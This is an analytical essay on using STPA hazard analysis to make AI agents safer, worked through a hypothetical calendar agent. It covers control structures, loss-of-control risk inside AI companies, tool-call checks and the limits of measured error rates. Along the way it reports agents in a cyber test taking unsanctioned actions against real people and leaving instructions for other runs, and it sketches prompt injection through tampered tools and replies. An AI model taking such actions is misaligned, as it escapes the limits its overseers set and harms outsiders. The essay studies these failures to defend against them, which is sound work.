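The figure is difficult to trace. Mylius attributes it to *STPA at Google*, a 2021 document by Tim Falzone, who facilitates STPA at Google, and John Thomas, the co-author of the STPA handbook. Google's article for USENIX doesn't include the pilot or the four incidents. Mylius quotes the sentence twice with slightly different wording, and the second version adds the word "other", giving "at least 4 other major incidents". This might mean that the engineers began with an incident they already knew about and judged that the same analysis would have prevented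 four more.

In either version, this is the company's own judgement in hindsight, written together with one of the method's developers. For an analysis to prevent an incident, it isn't enough for someone to find the defect. Someone also has to give it priority, fix it before the incident, and get the fix right. If each of these three steps had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all three would be

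0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

and the analysis would have prevented about two of the four incidents. It would also help to know how many major incidents the same systems had in total, since four out of five would be a very different result from four out of 50.

The pilot may have been worthwhile even so. If "part-time" means half-time, it took about five months of one person's work, and preventing a single major outage at a company of Google's size would probably pay for that. A developer with one calendar agent would lose less from a failure, but would also need a much smaller analysis.

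The published figures on effort are hard to compare with each other:

| Analysis | Effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study, as Mylius reports it | Two engineers, part-time, five months | Defects behind at least four major incidents |
| Road closures, before construction | Five engineers, about 27 hours in total | Seven design flaws |
| Various complex systems | Engineer-weeks for each | Hundreds of scenarios in total |
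| A training programme in generative AI | Three people, about 50 hours over four months | Findings that the team calls accurate but not exhaustive |

The last row comes from MIT PSAS's *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a set of slides from MIT's STPA workshop. The team applied the method to a programme that selects and maintains training material for different divisions, so most of the controllers were people. They met for about an hour a week because nobody had more time. The slides support the claim that a useful STPA can be small. However, a "scenario" in one row may be much smaller than a "flaw" in another, so hours per finding would not be a meaningful measure of effort.

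### The cost of learning the method

None of these figures appear to include the time people spent learning STPA. Google held its first class in 2021 for 40 employees and then ran sessions based on existing teaching materials. According to Holthaus, who develops the training, the usual examples didn't persuade people. After hearing about the Mars Polar Lander, they said it was interesting but they didn't see how it applied to software with no machinery attached.

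The trainers then tried a two-day workshop on control structures alone. Each of the seven participants brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. The participants found it hard to choose the right level of detail. A typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, which stand for software with millions of lines of code, so the analyst has to leave out nearly everything. Holthaus writes that this takes practice and help from experts, and that two days weren't enough.

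Google then ran a three-day workshop on the whole method, built around one of its own examples. It filled up within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Most attendees said they enjoyed it, but most of them didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems. Google has since moved towards short recorded lessons, with templates that participants fill in for their own system as they go.

This is some of the most useful evidence about how much effort the method takes, partly because it is unflattering to the people reporting it. The 27-hour figure for the road closures applies to a team that includes someone like Klein. A small company building a calendar agent probably doesn't employ anyone like him, so its developer would have to spend time learning the method before finding anything. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn it within a few weeks,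 but he gives no estimate for software developers, who are more likely to be building agents.

He also argues that later analyses should take less work, because a team can reuse much of its control structure and can see which parts a change affects. Nobody in these accounts has measured the savings, but the claim is plausible for an agent. If the developer replaces the email tool, the losses stay the same, and only the entries that involve `send_email` need another look. A new model version is less convenient because it may affect every decision the agent makes. The unsafe control actions would still apply, since they don't depend on why the model acts, but the developer would have to repeat any tests of how often the model takes them.

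### Three methods on one coding agent

Google's cases mostly concern programs with hand-written rules. For systems built on trained models, the evidence is largely worked examples, such as the three case studies that Rismani and colleagues published with PHASE. Mylius's paper is an earlier example, which applies the method to an agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The analysts in such studies had often developed the adaptation they were testing, as with PHASE and DeepSTPA. The examples show that analysts can complete the steps and get sensible results, but not that the results are better than another method's.

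*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* comes closest to a comparison, because it applies three methods to the same coding agent:

| Method | What it asks | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Is the published plan for controlling the system complete and consistent? | About 50 items that are missing or unclear |
| STPA | How could control of the system become inadequate? | Six losses, eight hazards, and the scenarios behind them |
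| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Could ordinary variation in people's work cause harm even if every control works as designed? | Four patterns of gradual or sudden weakening |

STECA requires a document describing how a system is supposed to be run. AI companies don't publish one, so the researchers wrote one for a generic company by combining safety frameworks, risk reports, model descriptions, and laws in force. The document describes 15 controllers: five AI systems, four infrastructure components, and six human roles. When the researchers couldn't find in the sources who carries out an action or what information comes back, they recorded a gap instead of guessing.

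In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as whistleblowers' accounts and research on how companies operate. Each requirement then counts as met, violated or unknown, and each unknown identifies something specific a company could disclose.

The roughly 50 items are unevenly distributed. The public documents describe enforcement and monitoring in some detail, and most of the questions about them concern quantity, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of changes. The documents say much less about governance, and the actions without a named owner are governance actions. Two of these, assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter, correspond to legal obligations, so outsiders should be able to find out who is responsible.

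Of the six losses, the STPA part concentrates on the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. Loss of control is easy to overlook because it can develop gradually. Most of the published scenarios concern people who make the right decision too late because a procedure is slow or a signal is stuck in a queue.

The FRAM analysis identified a risk that the team's STPA did not. Over several months, a company might grant exceptions to its rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the amount of work grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, so safeguards meant to back each other up may weaken together. The user of the calendar agent could similarly exempt one colleague after another from the approval step until hardly any emails need approval.

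An STPA analyst could have expressed this too. "The user does not review the exemptions after adding several" is a command not given, one of the four standard types of unsafe control action. But the analyst would first have to think of reviewing exemptions as a control action, and nothing in the agent's list of tools suggests it. FRAM leads there more directly because the analyst asks how people's habits change. This favours using more than one method, although a team with limited time may have to choose one.

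The researchers also report dropping two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it was just ordinary software quality management. Few published accounts of applying the method describe what didn't work, and reporting the dropped patterns makes the remaining ones more credible.

The paper acknowledges considerable limits. The company is a composite, so the findings don't support definite conclusions about any real one. FRAM was designed for observing how people actually work, but the researchers had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls and that technology behaves consistently. The researchers had to set aside the second assumption for an AI agent. The STPA covered only some of the possible unsafe control actions.

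They also chose not to rank the hazards, because the data needed to judge severity and likelihood isn't public. The 50 items are therefore a list of things to check inside a company, and their number doesn't measure how unsafe the industry is.

The paper concludes that none of its findings would have emerged from tests of the model alone. This is true almost by definition, since a test of what a model can do doesn't cover who maintains a policy. It would be more informative to see which gaps an experienced auditor finds in the same documents without using any of the three methods.

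### What a fair comparison would need

The recent work on AI agents adds little to the few scientific comparisons of STPA with other techniques. The team that used three methods rejected fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP because of their assumptions, without trying them on the coding agent. Mylius compared his results with a published outline of a safety argument and found causes that the outline had left out, but the outline wasn't meant to be exhaustive. He acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found much the same things.

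Mylius recommends that AI companies run a pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare the results with the risks that current techniques have already identified, and record how long the analysis took. This would be a good start, but he would judge the pilot by the new scenarios STPA finds, a measure that can only favour STPA. The company should also count the risks its current techniques found and STPA missed.

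None of these teams compared an agent built with STPA to the same agent built without it. Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model and had no working agent. Their work, Google's, and the coding agent study therefore show that STPA finds plausible, fixable problems, but they can't show whether it makes agents safer.

A trial with calendar agents would be feasible. One group of developers could use STPA and another could spend the same number of hours on an ordinary design review. Testers would then give both agents the same invented appointments and count leaks, late notices and unfinished tasks. Suppose one agent leaks private details in 2% of runs and the other in 1%. With the usual statistical conventions (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the number of runs needed for each agent is about

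n ≈ 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

Running an agent this many times is quite cheap, but the result would only show that these two agents differ, perhaps because one developer was more careful than the other. Testing STPA itself would require many developers in each group, which would cost much more than many runs.

Testing the methods on past incidents would be cheaper. A company like Google could take systems that have had outages, give the design documents from before the outages to analysts who don't know about them, and see which method leads more analysts to the cause. The fertiliser plant study that Leveson rates highly did roughly this, with two expert teams and one incident. We would learn more from repeating it with 20 incidents than from another 20 success stories.

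### How much analysts differ

Any such test also has to deal with differences between analysts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* accepts that its results depend on who did the analysis, but doesn't measure by how much. Its analysis can be set beside Mylius's, since both concern an agent deployed inside an AI company and both draw the boundary around the company:

| | Mylius | *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* |
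|---|---|---|
| Losses | 6 | 6 |
| Losses in focus | Intellectual property | Intellectual property and human control |
| Hazards | 18 | 8 |
| Parts of the control structure | 14 entities | 3 controllers and the codebase |

Most of these differences were deliberate. Mylius started from a detailed published scenario about one threat, while the later team kept its model highly abstract so that it would be readable. The two analyses also weren't independent, because the later paper cites Mylius and acknowledges his comments.

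Apart from scope, the two papers also differ in how they word hazards. The four hazards that Mylius prints all have the agent as their subject, although the handbook advises against naming a component in a hazard. The later paper's main example, a mismatch between safeguards and the model's abilities, describes the whole system. The wording affects what an analyst finds. If the calendar agent's first hazard were "the agent sends private information", the analyst might never consider the tampered email tool, because in that case the agent sends nothing wrong.

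A developer can make use of disagreement between analysts. Suppose two people analyse the calendar agent separately. The first finds 12 loss scenarios and the second finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second person found half of what the first one did, which suggests that this person finds about half of everything there is to find. The total would then be about

N ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the two analysts found 16 different scenarios, so about four are probably still missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. For hazard analysis, the estimate is likely to be too low, because both analysts tend to find the obvious scenarios and miss the obscure ones. It also depends on someone deciding when two differently worded scenarios are the same. It is still better than having no idea how many scenarios one analyst has missed, but it doubles the labour.

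### Language models as analysts

The main reason to let a language model do part of the analysis is to save labour. Mylius argues that STPA suits this because it divides the work into small, clearly defined tasks and records how each result follows from earlier ones. A reviewer can then check one link at a time, such as whether a certain command leads to a certain hazard. He notes that this is true of other systematic methods too. He also cites a 2025 study by Graydon and Lehman, which concluded that using language models to write or assess safety arguments should count as experimental until further research shows that it works.

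Researchers have begun to use language models for parts of the work. In the study of the coding agent, one model instance proposed loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, and a second grouped them into general types. Models also helped the team read source documents and suggested FRAM patterns. The researchers reviewed the output themselves but warn that the models may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they describe the results as candidates.

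Reviewers are good at removing wrong entries from a list but much worse at noticing missing ones. If a model proposes ten scenarios for `send_email`, a developer can reject the three that make no sense, but the list won't help them notice an eleventh that the model missed. It may help if the developer writes down a few scenarios before looking at the model's list, because the list can easily limit what anyone thinks about.

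A second instance of the same model is also a poor substitute for a second analyst. Both instances learned from the same text and probably overlook the same things. If each finds 12 scenarios and 11 are the same, the formula above gives a total of about 13, which makes the analysis look almost complete even though the true number could be much higher. A person and a model would probably make a better pair, because they are less likely to overlook the same things.

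Checking also takes time, as it would have for the trail assistant's 1,159 hazards. Ten proposed scenarios for each of the calendar agent's nine unsafe control actions would make 90. If the developer needs five minutes to compare each scenario with the code and the tools' actual behaviour, the review takes seven and a half hours. Some of that time would be useful, since the analysis includes checking how `list_events` behaves anyway, but the developer could spend most of it rejecting variations on the same idea.

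Another reason to keep people involved is that their failure to answer a question can reveal a problem. In the podcast, Klein describes STPA as "a question-prompting engine", and much of what Google's engineers found came from asking developers questions. When Snover's colleagues ask a team what its system is for and nobody answers, the silence suggests that the team doesn't agree on the goal, and people who don't agree on the goal are unlikely to agree on what would count as a loss. A language model asked the same question would probably produce a plausible goal, and the analysis would continue without anyone noticing that the team had never agreed on one.

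The developer of the calendar agent could divide the work accordingly. A model can fill in the tables of contexts, look for commands that nobody has examined, and suggest ways a tool result might be wrong. The user, the attendees and whoever speaks for people like Dana still have to say which losses they can't accept. Someone who knows the calendar service has to check whether a scenario could really happen, because the model may describe how such services usually work rather than how this one does.

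## What the analysis can establish about an unpredictable model

Nobody has yet measured whether STPA makes agents safer, so much of the case for it rests on an argument. The argument requires no knowledge of what happens inside the model:

1. Hazards are states of the system, not of the model.
2. Every action by which the model could cause a hazard passes through an interface outside the model, where a program can stop it.
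3. Developers can state the constraint in terms of what that program sees.
4. The program and the labels it relies on are correct.

If all four are true, the hazard does not occur, whatever the model does. Doshi and colleagues reason this way when they propose that something independent of the agent should evaluate each tool call before it runs.

The third premise asks the most. Let *a* be an action, *s* the state of the system, and *v(a, s)* everything the program can see about the two. The premise requires that

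*a* in state *s* leads to the hazard ⇒ the program blocks *v(a, s)*

If a harmful email and a harmless one give the same *v*, the program has to block both or let both through.

The argument covers only the actions an agent takes, so a separate program must still handle notices the agent fails to send. The argument holds for those actions only if its premises are true of the particular agent.

### Advice that harms by being read

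Suppose the user asks the calendar agent whether the treatment can wait a week, and the agent replies that a week makes no difference. The user believes this, postpones the appointment and gets worse. The harm came from the agent's reply, without any tool call.

The first premise holds if an analyst treats "the user's screen shows false medical advice" as a state of the system. The advice also passes through an interface, the chat window, where a program could inspect it. But the third premise fails, because the program can't determine whether the advice is true. Hong and colleagues encountered this problem in the written policies they examined. They judged that ordinary code could not enforce a rule against giving information that neither the user nor the tools had supplied, or a rule that a medical assistant must stay neutral.

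The developer can still guarantee the form of the output. If the agent can show only fixed messages, such as a proposed time with a yes and a no button, it can't give medical advice. This restriction barely limits a calendar agent, but an agent whose job is to give advice couldn't work under it. For that kind of agent, STPA can help decide who reviews the advice and how mistakes are found, but it can't rule out mistakes.

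### One tool that holds countless actions

Now suppose the developer adds a fourth tool, `run_code`, so that the agent can work out free slots across time zones. A short program can read any file on the machine, contact any server, or send email directly if it finds a stored password. Email sent this way bypasses the check on `send_email`, so the second premise is false. An analyst could easily miss this, because `run_code` has one column in the table of unsafe control actions, like any other tool.

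Moving the interface outwards restores the premise. If the code runs on a separate machine with no network connection, no passwords, and only a list of busy times, its effects stay on that machine until it returns a result. The guarantee then covers only what enters and leaves the machine, not whether the code picks a sensible slot.

Internet access is a similarly broad permission. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 122 runs of a test in which agents had to solve a cyber security challenge. The institute had given them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. The institute found no real-world harm from these actions. The test conditions were unusual, because the institute had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.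 The agents acted through access they already had, and none broke out of its sandbox.

The premise can also fail when the tool is another agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL, a defence that separates an agent's plan from the untrusted data it reads. CaMeL's guarantee holds for each agent, but not for the combination when one agent calls another as a tool.

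### Sensitivity that depends on meaning

Software can protect the medical appointment without understanding its title by applying the rule that event details are private from anyone not attending. The rule works because, for most events, the people who may know the details are the people who attend. But suppose the user has a meeting titled "Price review: we can go up to 40 a unit" with a supplier. The supplier attends, so the rule allows a notice that quotes the title. Recognizing that the supplier must not read the title requires understanding it.

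A program that checks attendee lists cannot distinguish this notice from one for "Price review: May". The developer can let both through and accept that some business secrets will leak (L-5), or leave titles out of every notice to an outsider. Leaving titles out preserves the guarantee, but some recipients will have to work out which meeting has moved. A language model could flag suspicious titles and would probably catch this one. This would make leaks rarer, but the guarantee would then depend on what a model does.

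### Wrong labels

The fourth premise can fail through an ordinary mistake. The user means to add Bob Hale, a nurse at the clinic, to the medical appointment, but the calendar's autocomplete fills in Bob from work. The label now lists the colleague among the people who may see the event, so every check passes when the agent sends him the details.

The guarantee is now conditional on the labels, since it ensures only that no data flows to anyone they exclude. It is still useful because the error is now in an attendee list that the user can read and correct, and it exposes one event. A fault in whatever produces the labels would be much worse. If the software that imports invitations gave every event the same wrong label, all the checks that use those labels would fail together.

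The checking program can be wrong too, and a formal proof helps only if the running code matches what the proof describes.

### A systematic search is not a proof

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion covers only the hazards on the analyst's list. Leveson and Thomas claim in their handbook that including software and human operators in the analysis ensures that it includes "all potential causal factors in losses". But a year later, Leveson wrote in her paper on the risk matrix that nobody can ensure completeness in a process that isn't mathematical.

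The later statement seems right. A reviewer can check that every command has an entry for each type of unsafe control action, but no such check exists for the losses or for the variables that describe a context. Kroll and colleagues warn that a real system can behave in ways its designers did not assume.

Generating more entries doesn't solve this. Hong and colleagues used an automated form of STPA to write rules for an agent that works with medical records, and it produced 5,138 candidate requirements. They drew 205 at random, had a language model consolidate them into 77, and drew 20 of those. Random sampling suited their purpose, which was to get a plausible set of rules that they hadn't picked to support their argument. A hospital couldn't choose its requirements this way, because the most important one might be among the 4,933 that nobody looked at.

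A better reply is to make omissions less dangerous. Software that allows only listed actions depends less on a complete analysis, because forgetting an action only makes the agent less useful, and users will complain. If the software instead blocks only listed dangers, it does not block one the analyst forgot, and perhaps nobody notices until the harm is done.

It doesn't help when a permitted action has an effect nobody foresaw, as when Bob guesses at the treatment from a regular pattern of fixed notices.

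### Whether to estimate probabilities

Leveson calls the likelihood of a hazardous event "impossible to predict with any accuracy". According to the handbook, this is because probabilities require failures that occur at random in a stable pattern, and software and people don't fail that way. One of its examples is an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

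The opposing tradition, which defines risk as the expected value of harm, is much older. *Definitions and Terminology* traces this definition to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre and notes that most engineering notions of risk derive from it. On this view, an analysis without probabilities leaves out one of the two components of risk.

A language model seems to suit de Moivre better than the Mars lander's software did. It usually draws its output from a probability distribution, and a developer can run it a thousand times and count the mistakes. Suppose each email has a probability *p* of leaking something private, and that no email's chance depends on what happened with the others. The probability of at least one leak in *n* emails is then

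P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an agent that sends 30 emails a day, this gives:

| Leaks per email | One day (30 emails) | 20 working days (600) | 250 working days (7,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 45% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 6% | 53% |

An agent that handles 999 out of 1,000 emails correctly will almost certainly leak something within a year. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, illustrates "guaranteed safety" with an agent that executes only actions evaluated as 99.9% safe. If each action had exactly a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance of at least one unsafe action would exceed 50% after 693 actions.

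The independence assumption is wrong for the calendar agent. If each meeting has six other attendees who all get the same text, either all six emails leak or none do. The 7,500 emails are then 1,250 separate notices, and at one leak in 1,000 the chance of a leak within the year falls from 99.9% to 71%. Each leak reaches six people, so the expected number of leaked emails stays the same.

Researchers disagree about whether dependence between errors makes agents more or less reliable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that errors clustered when two models worked through simulated household tasks, so multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimated the agents' reliability. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes the opposite, that positively correlated errors make long tasks exponentially more likely to fail. A rising error rate can have this effect, but correlation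 alone can't if the average error rate stays the same, because clustering leaves more runs without any error. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

Repeating a call also helps less when the errors are dependent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes running a model several times and taking a majority vote. If each of three calls errs 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority errs only about 0.03% of the time. The paper treats the errors as independent because each call uses a different random seed. But all three calls receive the same event title, and if it is "Lunch with Sam", all three may fail to identify the event as a job interview.

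The chance of recovering from an error also affects how many runs survive. Wang and colleagues give an illustrative model in which a run has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step and, once it has gone wrong, a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of correcting a run that has gone wrong, about 60% survive. This benefit applies to errors that can be corrected, such as a wrong meeting time, but not to a leak, which can't be undone.

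The strongest objection to a measured rate is that it applies only to the test conditions. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5, the share of runs that broke a rule fell from 52% to 20% on one benchmark. An attacker can also choose inputs that the test never included. The institute's result of 10 runs out of 122 is a poor estimate of a general rate because 17 of the 19 actions came from a single model. The runs weren't independent either, since one agent left instructions in public that agents in other runs found and used.

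Measured rates are useful for comparing two model versions, or for showing that a safeguard inside the model isn't enough, but they are a bad reason to drop a hazard that leads to irreversible harm. The table supports Leveson's practical advice on this point, even for someone who trusts the estimates more than she does. She does accept that, for critical hardware failures, engineers can compute the effect of a backup part. For other causes, she looks at how well the design controls them. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis she supervised, likewise uses the effectiveness of mitigations as a proxy for probability.

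The same arithmetic applies to the labels. If one event in 1,000 has a wrong label, an agent that handles thousands of events will encounter some mislabeled ones, no matter how strict the check is.

### The cost in usefulness

Worst-case reasoning also blocks harmless actions, because a program must treat cases the same way when it can't tell them apart. Doshi and colleagues deliberately make this tradeoff because they want guarantees "even if this means accepting reduced autonomy and utility". They add that some high-stakes settings may call for very limited autonomy or no agent at all.

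The restrictions can remove the reason for having an agent, as when the single rescheduling tool rules out negotiation by email. In another example, from Hong and colleagues, a benchmark tells an airline's agent not to offer compensation unless the passenger explicitly asks. Code can't judge what counts as asking, so they suggest blocking the compensation tools until the passenger's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A passenger who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing. They present this as a trade-off that developers have to weigh.

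One reply is that the list of losses already includes some kinds of uselessness, such as late notice (L-3), so the analysis can show that a restriction goes too far. Hong and colleagues also found, encouragingly, that software checks didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. But they compared the same agents on the same tasks, with and without checks, so their result doesn't account for tasks that a developer gave up on at the design stage, such as negotiating with Bob.

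Developers can often recover part of what they gave up. The calendar agent could send Bob a fixed message with three possible times, each with a link to click. The fixed wording would prevent the agent from mentioning the clinic, and Bob's answer would come back as a time instead of text, so it couldn't carry planted instructions. This would handle most rescheduling, but a colleague couldn't use it to explain why none of the times work.

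### Narrow agents and general ones

The benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed give some support to Doshi and colleagues' view that precise requirements are feasible mainly for agents with one task. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents includes checkable rules for the agent as a whole, compared with five of the 25 for single-domain agents. This evidence is indirect, because a benchmark shows which rules its developers wrote, not which rules they could have written. Most of the single-domain benchmarks also lack such rules.

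Rules can be unclear even in a narrow domain. In one task from a customer management benchmark, an agent has to refuse to say whether a sales lead qualifies, because answering would breach privacy. In another task it has to answer a nearly identical question, so no single rule fits both.

The claim that only task-specific agents can have precise requirements also seems too strong. "No file marked confidential may leave the company" is precise whatever the agent is working on, and the flow rules that Sistla and colleagues enforce on coding agents are of this type. Rules that depend on an action's purpose are harder to check. The calendar agent should email only people affected by a change, and a program can check this because the agent has just one reason to send email. A general assistant that emails a stranger could be ordering flowers or giving away a contract, and the address alone doesn't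 show which.

A general-purpose agent can have precise requirements that protect particular data and resources. These requirements give much less protection against an agent that uses its permissions for the wrong purpose, such as booking the wrong flight with a card it is allowed to use. A company that wants stronger guarantees could divide a general assistant into several narrow agents with separate tools, but it would then have to analyse what the agents pass to each other.

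### When to analyse again

None of the four premises refers to a particular model, so in principle the guarantee still holds when the model is updated. In practice, developers rely on assumptions about what the model can or will do. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had not told the agents not to manipulate people, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

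*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* turns its hazard of mismatched safeguards into a constraint that must hold at all times. To satisfy this constraint, a company would have to test each new version against the analysis before deploying it.

A component can become unsafe when its surroundings change, even if the component itself doesn't. Kroll and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which included a subsystem that Boeing had already used in a military tanker. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in the tanker was sufficient evidence that it was safe. But the subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, pilots weren't told about key differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A calendar agent that has worked well inside a company could become unsafe when the company lets customers book meetings through it, because strangers can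 then write text that the model reads.

Other changes are gradual. Leveson writes that systems migrate towards higher risk over time, and in *Engineering a Safer World* her search for causes includes how controls degrade. She recommends tracking the assumptions behind an analysis while the system is in use. *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* describes how to find warning signs specific to one system, as an alternative to general ones such as a maintenance backlog. For the calendar agent, the following findings should trigger a new analysis of at least the part shown:

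| Finding | What to analyse again |
|---|---|
| The provider releases a new model version, or tests reveal a new ability | Whether every action still passes through a checked interface, and any safeguard that relies on the model's behaviour |
| The developer adds or updates a tool | The tool's unsafe control actions, its labels, and its combinations with other tools |
| A new group of people uses the agent, or someone uses it for another task | Stakeholders, losses and hazards |
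| Someone discovers a wrong label | The source of the label, and all other data labelled by the same source |
| The software blocks a kind of call that the analysis did not foresee | The loss scenarios, and whether the same cause could lead to a call that passes |
| Users approve nearly every request within a second or two | Every constraint that relies on confirmation |
| The system enters a hazardous state, even if nobody suffers harm | The premise that failed, and every other constraint that depends on it |

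The developer can't count on the agent to report these findings. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a language model to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Someone therefore has to read the logs of blocked calls and corrected labels. The work stays manageable if the analyst lists each constraint's assumptions next to it, because the reader then has to check only a few entries when there is a new tool or model version.
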